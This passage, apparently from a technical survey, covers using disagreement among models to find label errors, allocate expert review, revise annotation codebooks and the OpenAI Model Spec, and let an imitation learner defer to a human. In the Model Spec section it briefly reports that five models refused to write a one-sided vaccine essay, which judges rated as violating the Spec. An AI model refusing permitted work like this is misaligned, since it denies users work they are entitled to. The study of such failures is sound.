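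Scores on the reviewed items are hard to interpret for the same reason. GPT-5.5 scores 66% on the 307 reviewed items that stayed in the test and 96% on the whole test. Since its variants disagreed with the old labels on all 307, the 66% mainly measures how often the reviewers agreed with it.

The other 4,554 items kept their labels without any human review, so the overall error rate is unknown. Reviewers changed 58% of the labels that the models had flagged, but that figure doesn't apply to the rest. Philippov and colleagues also checked the unreviewed labels with five other model families. All five disputed 16 of the labels, and at least four disputed 51. No lexicographer has checked these cases, and the models could share errors that none of them would flag.

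### A control group in an earlier correction

In *TACRED Revisited*, Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020) had reviewers check some undisputed labels as well as disputed ones. TACRED is a collection of sentences, labeled by crowd workers, in which a program must identify the relation between two marked names or phrases, such as a person and their employer. Alt and colleagues ran 49 models and sent trained annotators every item in the development and test sets that at least half the models labeled differently from the crowd workers. They added a control group of items that at least 39 models had labeled the same way as the crowd workers.

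In the test set, the annotators changed 960 of 1,923 disputed labels (50%) and 38 of 427 control labels (9%). Disputed labels were therefore more than five times as likely to be changed, but the annotators also found many errors among labels the models agreed with. Correcting the test set raised the models' average score from 62.1 to 70.1 out of 100.

Even with a control group, the study doesn't give an overall error rate. Alt and colleagues sampled at most 20 control items for each kind of relation, so 407 of the 427 control items were labeled with a relation, although about 80% of TACRED's labels are "no relation". Neither group included items that between 11 and 24 models got wrong. *Re-TACRED* (2021), a later project to relabel the whole collection, also notes that the results are hard to generalize.

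*Re-TACRED* also points out that the annotators' answer options included the models' predictions. Alt and colleagues listed the options alphabetically without saying where each came from, and they included other relations that fit the two phrases. The predictions were probably a weaker cue than lexEN's highlights.

The TACRED annotators agreed far more often than the lexicographers. Two of them reached a κ of 0.85 on the disputed test items and 0.94 on the control group. The tasks differ too much to compare their κ values directly, but many of the disputed TACRED labels were probably mistakes that trained people could recognize. The lexEN project started from a test that other researchers had already corrected, so more of its remaining disputes were hard even for professionals.

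### When the expert's own solution is wrong

Answers from strong models now also expose mistakes in experts' own work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, for under $3 each on average. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and after they corrected these, Astra's answer proved right each time.

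Disputes like these are easier to settle than disputes about word senses, because an expert can check a calculation line by line to find the error. Agreement is also stronger evidence, because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess. If two independent calculations give the same number, both are probably right. But rechecking only the solutions that a model disputes misses any error that the model and the expert share. Some experts had used AI tools in their solutions, which makes shared errors more likely.

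*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found flawed problems or solutions in all six physics benchmarks it audited. These flaws accounted for 63% of the error cases that its experts examined. So when a strong model contradicts an expert's answer, it makes sense to have someone recheck that answer before using it to correct the model.

### A second opinion or a new item

If reviewers can be wrong, a team that can afford 300 verdicts has to decide whether to label 300 items once or 100 items three times. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the accuracy of a majority vote. If 2N+1 reviewers err independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

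q = Σ C(2N+1, i) p^(2N+1−i) (1−p)^i, for i from 0 to N,

where i is the number of reviewers who are wrong and C(2N+1, i) is the number of ways to choose them. For three reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, this gives 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%. Five such reviewers reach 94.2%.

Labeling 300 items once would thus produce about 60 wrong labels, and labeling 100 items three times would produce about 10. Repeated review is worth the expense for an answer key or a diagnosis, where each verdict has to be right on its own. But a model in training can average out random mistakes over many similar items, so it may learn more from 300 single labels.

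*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) proves that labeling each item once is the best use of a fixed budget if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. The paper's method trains a model on everyone's labels, estimates each worker's reliability from how often the worker agrees with the model, and retrains the model, weighting the labels by reliability. In one experiment with ten classes of pictures, single labels worked best even though only a fifth of the simulated workers were reliable and the rest guessed at random. The proof assumes plenty of unlabeled items and many labels per worker, and the experiment used 50,000 training pictures. A project with 300 expert verdicts has much less data for estimating reliability.

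Sheng and colleagues found that whether to relabel old items or label new ones depends on how much the model has already learned. On a mushroom data set, a model that had 100 items with 60% accurate labels gained more from more labels for the same items. With 50 items and 80% accurate labels, it gained more from new items. *ActiveLab* (2023) lets the learner do both, which worked at least as well as labeling only new items. It concludes that relabeling appears vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong. *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* adds that the choice also depends on the budget and on how flexible the classifier is. Reviewers who are right 80% of the time are therefore near the point where either choice can be better.

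The choice between getting a second opinion on an item and labeling a new one also depends on what the new item costs to obtain. When a committee splits evenly over an item, a verdict from a reviewer with 80% accuracy provides 0.28 bits of information, and a second such reviewer's verdict adds 0.18 bits on average. If another evenly disputed item is free, labeling it is the better choice. But if preparing it costs more than about half as much as a verdict, as it might when someone first has to take a medical scan, the second opinion provides more information per dollar.

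### Which verdicts to check again

A team that can afford only some second opinions has to choose which items to relabel. Sheng and colleagues found that relabeling every item in turn eventually worked better than choosing the items whose existing labels were most evenly split. If reviewers are right 60% of the time, an item with 600 "yes" and 400 "no" labels still looks disputed, although the answer is almost certain. An item with three wrong "yes" labels never gets another review, because its labels all agree.

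Their alternative estimates the probability that the current majority answer is wrong, starting from no knowledge of the reviewers' accuracy. The estimate is 31% after two "yes" labels and one "no", and 1.6% after five "yes" labels and no "no". They multiply this estimate by an uncertainty score from a committee of ten models and take the square root. An item therefore gets a high score only if both the labels and the models leave its answer in doubt.

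Sheng and colleagues tested these rules on 12 data sets with labels that were right 60% of the time. Relabeling items in turn gave an average accuracy of 73.7%. Choosing items by how uncertain their labels were gave 76.4%, choosing by the committee's uncertainty gave 78.8%, and combining the two gave 79.5%. The errors were simulated and equally likely on every item, which makes any method that relies on repeated labels look better than it would with real experts, who are more likely to make the same mistake on the same hard item.

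Shared mistakes are an even bigger problem if the second opinion comes from the same person. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) argues that asking one expert again can be treated as asking several annotators. This is reasonable for slips, such as clicking the wrong button, but an expert who misunderstands a rule will probably give the same wrong answer again, which only makes the error look more certain.

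### Sending disagreements to an arbitrator

Suppose two reviewers, each right 80% of the time, have judged an evenly disputed item. If they disagree, a third verdict adds 0.28 bits of information. If they agree, it adds only 0.07. So it makes sense to get two verdicts on every item and a third only when the two differ. In several European breast-screening programs, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third often settles their disagreements. Alt and colleagues also had a third annotator settle disagreements, but that annotator could consult the original crowd label, so the deciding verdict wasn't fully independent of the label under review.

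The arbitrator can also be a more expensive expert. In the following example, generalists charge $5 per verdict and are right 80% of the time, while specialists charge $20 and are right 95% of the time. All of them err independently.

| Procedure | Average cost per item | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One generalist | $5.00 | 80.0% |
| Two generalists, and another if they differ | $11.60 | 89.6% |
| Two generalists, and a specialist if they differ | $16.40 | 94.4% |
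| One specialist | $20.00 | 95.0% |
| Two specialists, and another if they differ | $41.90 | 99.3% |

Having a specialist judge only the items on which two generalists disagree costs 18% less than having one judge every item, and is nearly as accurate. Most of the remaining errors come from the 4% of items on which both generalists give the same wrong answer, because the specialist never sees these. If the generalists had similar training and gave the same wrong answer on 10% of items, even a perfect specialist could raise accuracy only to 90%.

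Majority voting can also waste a good reviewer's knowledge. Sheng and colleagues analyze panels of three reviewers with different accuracies. If the three are right 65%, 80% and 95% of the time, their majority is right only 91% of the time, so the best reviewer would do better alone. With accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%, the majority reaches 90.2%, barely better than the best reviewer alone. Weighting each vote by the logarithm of the reviewer's odds of being right avoids this loss. For the first panel, the weights are about 0.6, 1.4 and 2.9, so the other two reviewers can't outvote the best one.

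### Reviewers who decline to answer

A reviewer who has to answer every item will sometimes guess. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 items that evenly split the committee, and is right 95% of the time on 60 of them but can only guess on the other 40. If nothing distinguishes the guesses from the informed answers, the reviewer's overall accuracy is 77%, and each answer provides an average of 0.22 bits of information about the correct label. If the reviewer can abstain on the 40, the average across all 100 items rises to 0.43 bits, nearly twice as much.

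Abstentions can be informative. If reviewers decline mostly near the boundary between two classes, a cluster of abstentions suggests where the boundary is. The lexicographers could also give a reason for declining. For 77 of the 363 items, at least one of them declined, most often because the dictionary lacked the right sense. In one sentence, "mute" described politicians who choose to stay silent, but the dictionary's only sense was being unable to speak because of hereditary deafness, so a forced answer would have been wrong.

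However, people differ in how readily they abstain, and one lexicographer said that no sense applied more often than the other two lexicographers did. If a single abstention were enough to remove an item, the strictest reviewer would decide what stays. Philippov and colleagues required two abstentions, so the 50 items on which only one reviewer abstained weren't removed for that reason alone.

### Information per dollar and per minute

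Reviewers differ in price and accuracy, and items differ in how long they take to judge. A simple rule is to choose the item and reviewer with the highest expected information per unit of cost. If a fraction F of the committee predicts "yes" and the reviewer is right with probability a on items of this kind, the score is

[H(Fa + (1−F)(1−a)) − H(a)] / cost,

where H is the entropy in bits and the cost can be in dollars or minutes.

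This rule can reverse a ranking by disagreement. Suppose the committee splits evenly over item A, which a reviewer takes 12 minutes to judge with 65% accuracy. The committee splits 90% to 10% over item B, which the reviewer takes three minutes to judge with 90% accuracy. If the reviewer were always right and both items took the same time, A would provide about twice as much information as B. At the actual times and accuracies, B provides 0.070 bits per minute and A provides only 0.0055.

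Reviewers' errors remove more of the information in a label as a search approaches the boundary between two classes. Suppose reviewers judge whether numbers lie above a hidden cut-off, and their probability of being right is 0.5 plus the number's distance from the cut-off. At a distance of 0.125, they are right 62.5% of the time, and a verdict on a number that evenly divides the models yields 0.046 bits. At a distance of 0.025, it yields 0.0018 bits, about 25 times less. Close to the cut-off, though, the two labels are almost equally good, so a wrong choice may do little harm. Zhu and Nowak construct problems in which a learner keeps querying such items and neglects others where its mistakes matter more. After B labels, its excess error is still at least proportional to 1/B.

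Cheap reviewers often provide more information per dollar. On an evenly disputed item, a crowd worker who charges $1 and is right 70% of the time provides 0.12 bits per dollar, compared with 0.036 for the $20 specialist. If their errors were independent, a majority of 15 crowd workers would match the specialist's 95% accuracy for $15. But if most crowd workers share a misconception about some kind of item, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The rule also doesn't account for the consequences of mistakes. If a mistake on item A could harm a patient and one on item B would only misfile an email, A may be worth the 12 minutes anyway.

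To use the rule, a team needs to know how accurate its reviewers are on disputed items, which can differ from their accuracy on ordinary ones. If a specialist is right 95% of the time on ordinary items but only 70% of the time on evenly disputed ones, a verdict on an evenly disputed item provides a sixth of the information the team would expect from the 95% figure.

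## Using disagreement to find faults in written instructions

A team that controls the rules its models follow can use disagreements to find a faulty rule and rewrite it. The lexEN reviewers, in contrast, could remove a sentence from the test when the dictionary lacked the right sense of a word, but the gap in the dictionary remained.

This approach works only if the models disagree because the rules or the texts are unclear, not because one model is weak. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares language models with people, including crowd workers and students trained in political science, who applied the same codebooks to the same texts. The models tended to disagree on texts that also divided attentive human coders. The paper proposes that people review those texts, since they are the most likely to reveal ambiguities.

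### A codebook for tutoring sessions

He and colleagues tested whether experts' answers about disputed cases can improve a codebook. They used the codebook from a project on what tutors do in online mathematics lessons for schoolchildren. It has 29 labels for a tutor's moves, such as giving a hint or praising an outcome, and annotators leave an utterance unlabeled if none fits. Two education researchers finished an early version in January 2026. Over the next six months, they labeled new utterances separately, discussed their differences until they agreed, and revised the codebook. The 4,032 labels they agreed on served as the test set.

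The experiment reused the January codebook, with six models from six developers labeling 6,595 other utterances. The models came from different developers because asking one model to imitate each expert had produced little variety. Agreement (κ) was between 0.68 and 0.90 when one model played different experts, but only 0.48 to 0.64 when different models played the same expert.

They scored each utterance by vote entropy, scaled to reach 1 when all six models choose different labels. A three-to-three split scores 0.39. They then averaged the scores for each label, giving more weight to utterances where more models had chosen it. "Revoicing" averaged 0.64 and "restating" 0.60, while the label for telling students they are correct averaged 0.19.

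The experts then gave input in three ways. Each covered 12 labels, four each from the most disputed, middle and least disputed thirds. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the revisions in every case.

- **Editing drafts.** GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the codebook entries after seeing disputed utterances and each model's reasons for its choice. The experts accepted, rejected or edited the changes.
- **Answering questions.** GPT-5.6 Sol looked for recurring ambiguities in the disputes and wrote six questions per label, for example about where one label ends and a similar one begins. The experts answered without seeing the utterances, and their answers guided the revision.
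- **Labeling with reasons.** The experts labeled 120 disputed utterances, 60 each, and explained every choice. They saw the surrounding conversation but not the models' answers. GPT-5.6 Sol revised the codebook using only rules that it could trace to their reasons.

The same six models then labeled the test set with each codebook. The table shows the best version of each method. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the models find most cases of a label and rarely apply it wrongly.

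| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy | F1, most disputed labels | F1, middle | F1, least disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January version | none | 53.4% | 0.295 | 0.546 | 0.660 |
| Model's revision, no expert | none | 53.1% | 0.323 | 0.519 | 0.674 |
| Editing drafts | 0.9 hours | 53.7% | 0.346 | 0.517 | 0.678 |
| Answering questions | 3.0 hours | 60.5% | 0.526 | 0.570 | 0.674 |
| Labeling with reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% | 0.568 | 0.595 | 0.727 |
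| Experts' July version | six months of revision | 57.8% | 0.429 | 0.581 | 0.667 |

Labeling with reasons raised accuracy by 11.5 points, or about 1,150 more correct labels for every 10,000 utterances. At the experts' pace of 2.8 minutes per case, labeling 1,150 utterances by hand would take 54 hours, while the 120 cases took less than six. Models can also use the revised codebook to label any number of further utterances without more expert time. But the models still disagreed with the experts' recorded label on 35% of the test set, so the codebook was far from replacing the experts' judgment.

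The improvement was largest where the models had disagreed most. The ten most disputed labels make up 28% of the test set but account for about 63% of the gain in overall F1. The ten least disputed labels, which make up more than half of the test set, account for another 29% of the gain.

### Why editing drafts barely helped

GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the revisions with access to the models' disagreements but no ruling on which model was right. In borderline cases, it had to guess how the experts would rule. The experts could correct a wrong guess only if they noticed it in a finished entry that may have read well.

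An earlier test supports this explanation. He and colleagues took 336 utterances on which the two experts had at first disagreed. Two copies of GPT-4o, an older model, were each given one expert's original label and debated each case for up to ten rounds. They reached the experts' eventual decision only 52% of the time, and 48% when each copy also imitated its expert. Two automatic methods for improving the codebook without expert labels instead lowered accuracy on a smaller test set, from 55.0% to 48.7% and 51.2%.

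Results from the different versions of the question method support the same conclusion. Revising 12 entries from the experts' answers alone gave an accuracy of 56.2%. Adding the disputed utterances and the models' reasons lowered it slightly, to 55.2%, while adding a summary of the recurring ambiguities raised it to 58.0%. Accuracy reached 60.5% when GPT-5.6 Sol could also revise the entries for other labels the experts had mentioned, 25 entries in total.

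The experts' ratings would have been a poor guide to which method worked. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave editing an average of 6.5 for how much they liked it and labeling 5.5. But they gave labeling a 7 for letting them express what they already knew, and editing a 4. Answering questions took the most mental effort, and both experts gave it the top score for making them notice distinctions they hadn't considered. A team still working out what its labels mean might therefore prefer questions, even though labeling produced the more accurate codebook.

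The study doesn't isolate the effect of the form of input, however. Editing came first, took less than a third as long as labeling, and covered different labels, including the four most disputed. Labeling came last, and one expert said that the quality of their answers changed along the way. The comparison between questions and labeling is fairer, because both covered the same 12 labels, took about three hours and led to revisions of 24 or 25 entries. Labeling still came after the questions, but the experts swapped labels between the two methods to limit what they could carry over.

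### What the three hours relied on

He and colleagues conclude that their method can shorten months of codebook revision to days. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the experts did the three exercises only after they had finished the July codebook. Each expert estimated spending about 300 hours on the whole project. They wrote their reasons in three hours, but they drew on what they had learned during that longer work. A newcomer to the data might have given vaguer or less consistent reasons.

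The July codebook may also have scored lower partly because people wrote it for other people. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the other revisions, and models may apply instructions more accurately when a model has worded them. A rewrite alone didn't help the January codebook, but that version had few examples or boundary rules to reword. Having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the July codebook without changing its content would show how much of the 7-point gap comes from wording.

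The results also come from a single project with two experts, who had decided the test labels themselves. Each method produced its codebooks only once. He and colleagues combined the six models' votes in eight ways, and labeling with reasons beat the July codebook every time. But all eight comparisons use the same predictions, so they don't show how much the result would vary if GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the revisions again or if other experts gave the reasons.

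### Conflicts in a model specification

The same idea applies to model specifications, documents that describe how AI developers want their models to behave. OpenAI publishes one, the Model Spec, and trains its models to follow it. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looks for places where the Model Spec's principles conflict or leave too much open, and cites query by committee as a related method. If models trained on the same document respond to a request in very different ways, the document may have given them conflicting or unclear guidance.

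The study started from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "business effectiveness" and "social equity". For each of 150,000 random pairs of these values, language models wrote a user's request that forces a trade-off between the two, along with two slanted versions in which the user clearly favors one of the values. Filtering left more than 410,000 requests, about 300,000 of them distinct enough to draw different behavior. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them.

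To compare the answers, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each value in each request. Each scale describes seven ways of responding, scored from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it). Claude then matched every model's answer to a point on the scale. In one request, an internet company asks whether it should charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones. Claude 4 Opus argued strongly for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability, so their scores for "social equity" would be far apart.

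The disagreement score for a request is

D = max(SD₁, SD₂),

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores for the two values. Zhang and colleagues count D ≥ 1.5 as high disagreement. If six models score 5 and six score 2, D is exactly 1.5. If eleven models score 5 and one scores 0, D is only 1.4, so a lone dissenter among twelve doesn't reach the threshold unless it takes the opposite extreme. The threshold therefore mostly selects requests that divide the models into sizable groups. More than 70,000 requests showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

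These counts don't show how often ordinary users run into such conflicts, because the requests are designed to force a trade-off and the slanted versions push the models further. The way researchers pose a question also affects how decisive models appear. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values but also let them answer "depends" or "equal preference". The models gave one of these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time.

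### When all five models fail

Zhang and colleagues then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole document and rated each answer as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed if at least two judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous, so a failure isn't always a clear violation. The table shows the results for 1,000 requests from each group. The last row is the third row divided by the second.

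| | Random requests | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the five OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| All five fail, if at least one does | 4.6% | 5.9% | 6.2% |

All five models failed 4.6 times as often on requests where they disagreed strongly as on random requests. When Zhang and colleagues sorted another sample by how much the five models disagreed, all five failed on 0.7% of the requests with the least disagreement and 9.7% of those with the most.

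They argue that these failures probably reveal faults in the document. If five models try very different answers and none is acceptable, the principles may not allow any acceptable answer. The last row of the table makes the numbers less conclusive. When at least one model fails, all five fail only slightly more often on disputed requests than on random ones, and the difference is within the margin of error. Disputed requests thus have more failures of every kind, as they would if they were simply harder to answer well.

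The examples are better evidence of a fault. Under the Model Spec, models should "assume best intentions" but also restrict potentially dangerous information. Suppose a user asks for something that has legitimate research uses but could also do harm, and the document doesn't list the risk. Answering may violate the safety restriction, and refusing may violate the instruction to assume best intentions. More training on the same text can't resolve this, because someone has to decide which principle takes priority.

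Models can disagree even when the instructions don't contradict each other. When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defense, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself, while others only refused, and the judges found all the responses compliant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Model Spec isn't detailed enough to distinguish the better answers, though a developer may want to leave some room for variation. Searching only for disagreement can also miss problems in the document, because the models sometimes all respond the same way. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the judges found that this violated the principle of presenting any point of view.

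### Judges who read the rules differently

The judges often disagreed about what the Model Spec requires. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of the answers, and κ for all three was 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet marked 48% of the answers as failing, while o3 and Gemini each marked about 36%. The failure rates therefore depend heavily on how one combines the verdicts. Among the most disputed requests, all five models failed on 9.7% by majority vote, but on 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough.

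Zhang and colleagues treat the judges' disagreements as further evidence of unclear rules. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model wrote one. The judge o3 found this acceptable because the curriculum contained no false statements, while Claude found that leaving out well-established theories violated the requirement to be factual. Adding a sentence about deliberate omissions to the Model Spec could settle this. But the more ambiguous the document is, the less one can trust violation counts based on models' readings of it.

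OpenAI's later work suggests that judges need more guidance than the Model Spec alone. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, test OpenAI's models on 596 mostly everyday requests. They give the grading model a short, human-checked note on what compliance means for each request. The notes made grading more accurate, although they write that the Model Spec should be enough in theory. By this measure, compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 80% for o3 and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, partly because the older models came out before some of the current rules. These requests are much easier than the value conflicts, so the scores don't show whether OpenAI has resolved the contradictions that Zhang and colleagues found.

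Models can also depart from a clear rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons, including training that lags behind changes to the document and training that accidentally teaches the wrong behavior. It also lists ambiguity among the usual reasons for updating the text, since different reasonable readings can lead to different behavior. In a summary of their study, Zhang and colleagues likewise caution that gaps in the specification may not be the only reason models differ. They add that their list of values came from Claude's conversations and that Claude models did most of the scoring.

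### Rewriting the rules and testing again

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, revised written definitions to see whether disagreements went away, which Zhang and colleagues didn't do with the Model Spec. Berlin and Swanda worked on content moderation at Cisco, a company that sells security software. They replaced one-paragraph definitions of harassment, hate speech and nonviolent crime with much longer documents, and the one on harassment has more than 300 lines. When models from different developers disagreed about a conversation, an AI system traced the dispute to a passage in the document and proposed a change, which a person accepted, edited or rejected.

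They tested the definitions on real ChatGPT conversations that had not been used in the revisions. With the short definition, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed in 24 of every 1,000 conversations about whether the user intended harassment, compared with 1 in every 1,000 with the long definition. The largest reduction in disagreement for any pair of models was 57-fold.

People may find such long instructions hard to use. On a separate set of harmful requests, three human annotators who read the full document on nonviolent crime were not unanimous in 301 of every 1,000 cases, compared with 84 for three models. Berlin and Swanda found that the annotators tended to choose a single category even when several applied, and to react to violent language without checking the exceptions. Similarly, He and colleagues warn that a codebook written for models may be less useful to people.

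Even with the longer rules, three leading models still disagreed 191 times on the ChatGPT conversations. When Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample of these disagreements, most were ambiguous. Each model cited a passage that supported its answer, and a person could decide between them only by applying their own view of how suspicious to be of the user. Adding more exceptions may not help with such cases, because the rules don't specify how much benefit of the doubt a user deserves.

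One alternative is to tell models how to interpret unclear rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows this idea from American law, where established principles limit how judges can interpret a statute. It gives models similar instructions and also repeatedly rewrites ambiguous rules. Both showed some early promise in making interpretations more consistent.

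But consistency is a weaker goal than accuracy. A definition that classed all violent fiction as a crime would produce near-perfect agreement and many wrong labels. Berlin and Swanda therefore also compare the models' labels with people's, and report that a series of narrow changes raised the F1 score for harassment from 0.47 to 0.65. They acknowledge that some disagreements don't reveal a real gap in the rules, that the AI system's proposals sometimes mislead reviewers, and that rare problems may never show up as disagreements.

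### No test against randomly chosen cases

He and colleagues show that experts' rulings on disputed cases can improve a codebook, but they don't show that the cases need to be disputed. None of their three methods gave the experts randomly chosen utterances. Explaining 120 ordinary decisions might also have improved the sparse January codebook, but the study didn't measure by how much.

A random sample might have covered similar labels to the disputed one. If random utterances resembled the test set, about 34 of 120 would belong to the ten most disputed labels. The disagreement method deliberately spread its choices and picked 40 of its 120 cases to represent labels from that group. Its main advantage would then have to come from choosing harder examples of each label, which reveal more about where one label ends and another begins. In a direct test, experts would label and explain 120 random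 utterances and 120 disputed ones, and the same model would revise the codebook from each set. At the original study's pace, this would take about 11 hours of expert time in total. It would need new experts or a new set of labels, because the original two experts have already worked through the disputes.

Zhang and colleagues did include random requests, but models judged the answers, so the study doesn't measure what a human reviewer would find in a given amount of time. They leave human feedback on the requests to future work. If the judges' majority verdicts were right, a person reviewing 500 random requests would find about 5 or 6 on which all five OpenAI models fail, compared with about 25 among 500 disputed ones. The reviewer would still have to decide how many of those failures came from the Model Spec rather than the models, and disputed requests might take longer to judge.

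## An imitator that asks a human when plausible models disagree

A team can correct a wrong label or rewrite a vague rule later, but it may not be able to undo an action that a machine takes on a wrong prediction. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) use disagreement between models to decide whether a machine should act. Their learner imitates a human demonstrator, such as a driver, by estimating how likely the human is to take each action. The more its plausible models of the human disagree, the more likely it is to let the human take the next action.

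Imitation is harder than classification because each action affects what the learner sees next. A small steering error can put a car in a position the human never got into, where the learner has no examples to follow. Earlier guarantees for imitation assumed that the environment restarts, so a crash would not be permanent. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption. Their learner also has no separate training phase, so it asks the human often at first and less as it learns.

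### Which models count as plausible

The learner starts with a prior over models of the demonstrator and updates it using only the actions the human takes. At each step it ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps a "top set". If w_n is the posterior probability of the nth model in the ranking, that model belongs to the top set when

w_n ≥ α (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n),

where α is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose five models have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1%. The third has 15.8% of the combined probability of the first three, and the fourth has 4.0% of that of the first four. The top set therefore contains three models if α is 0.1 and four if α is 0.03. It can never contain more than 1/α models.

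The learner takes each action with a probability equal to the lowest that any model in the top set assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the learner asks the human to choose the action, and that choice becomes a new label.

Suppose a car can brake or drive on, and the top set contains three models.

| | Brake | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% |
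| Model B | 80% | 20% |
| Model C | 60% | 40% |
| Lowest | 60% | 10% |

The learner brakes on its own 60% of the time, drives on 10% of the time and asks the human the other 30%. With two actions, the chance of asking equals the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities of braking. If the models gave 99%, 98% and 97%, the learner would ask 2% of the time. If all three gave 50%, it would never ask, because a random choice would match the human's behavior.

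Once a model is in the top set, its posterior probability makes no difference. If a lower α added a fourth model that assigned braking a probability of only 5%, the learner would ask the human 85% of the time, even if that model's posterior probability were just 4%.

Suppose model B is correct. The human takes control 30% of the time and brakes in 80% of those cases, so the car brakes 84% of the time overall and drives on 16%. If the human were always in control, these figures would be 80% and 20%. Neither action can become more than 1.3 times as likely as it would be then. In general, if the correct model is in the top set and the chance of asking is θ, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely.

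### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the prior probability of the correct model. Cohen and colleagues prove that this model stays in the top set at every step, forever, with probability at least

1 − α/w.

If w is 1/1,000 and α is 1/100,000, this is 99%. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the underlying result by comparing the inverse of the correct model's posterior probability to a share price. The price doesn't rise on average, so the chance that it ever rises 100-fold is at most 1%. The correct model's posterior is therefore unlikely to fall far below its prior.

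A second theorem limits how often the learner asks. If θ_t is its chance of asking at step t, then

E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ s, where s = (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The sum covers all future steps, so the chance of asking must fall toward zero. The total number of queries can still grow without limit. If θ_t fell as 1/√t, for example, the learner would make about 200 queries in the first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 in the first million.

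The bound is also very large. With two actions, a prior w of 1/2 for the correct model and an α of 1/200, s is 960 million. If w and α both become ten times smaller, s grows about 10,000-fold.

The learner asked far less often in a simulation. A travel agent recommended restaurants to three clients by choosing four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant had a Michelin star. The agent made each choice at random, with probabilities that depended on the client, and a client quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching those probabilities. The learner considered 531,441 models of the agent, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 times, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit. For this problem s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the theorem gives no useful estimate of the human's workload.

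The last theorem concerns bad events, such as a crash. It assumes that an action has the same consequences whether the human or the learner chose it. Let p be the probability that the event happens within t steps if the human is always in control. Let q be the probability that it happens with the learner while the correct model stays in the top set. The proof shows that

q × exp(−(t²s/q)^(1/3)) ≤ p,

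and the theorem solves this for an upper limit on q. If the human would never cause the event, p is zero and so is q. The limit is very weak for events that are merely unlikely. With 1,000 steps and an s of 960 million, it says nothing about q unless p is below about 10^(−42,800).

The limit is weak because small increases in risk multiply. A 10% chance of asking on each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to 1.1²⁰, or 6.7, times as likely. The theorem on queries also holds only on average, so a rare bad event might occur in just those runs where the learner asks unusually often.

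The total risk also includes the chance, at most α/w, that the correct model drops out of the top set. To guarantee that this chance is below one in a billion, α must be a billion times smaller than w. That makes s 10²¹ times larger than it would be with α at w/100.

### Queries that also prevent mistakes

The imitator's queries improve its later predictions, as in query by committee. They also stop it from acting on a guess, so it has to ask in cases where a committee would not. In the braking example, all three models assign braking the higher probability, so their votes would be unanimous and the vote entropy would be zero. The imitator still asks 30% of the time because it has to match the human's probabilities, not just the most likely action.

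An unlikely model also has more influence here than in query by committee. A committee drawn from the posterior would rarely include a model with a probability of 4%, but any model in the top set can make the imitator ask the human by disagreeing with the others. This rule is closer to CAL, which queries an item if any two surviving hypotheses disagree, though the imitator ignores models below its threshold.

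*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) had earlier set out a similar requirement for predictions. For each question, the learner must either give an answer within a set error ε or say "I don't know" and receive an answer, which may be noisy. A run fails if any prediction is inaccurate, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen limit. The number of "I don't know" responses must also be limited, even if an adversary chooses the questions. This suits a machine that acts in the world, because its own actions can lead to situations unlike any it has seen.

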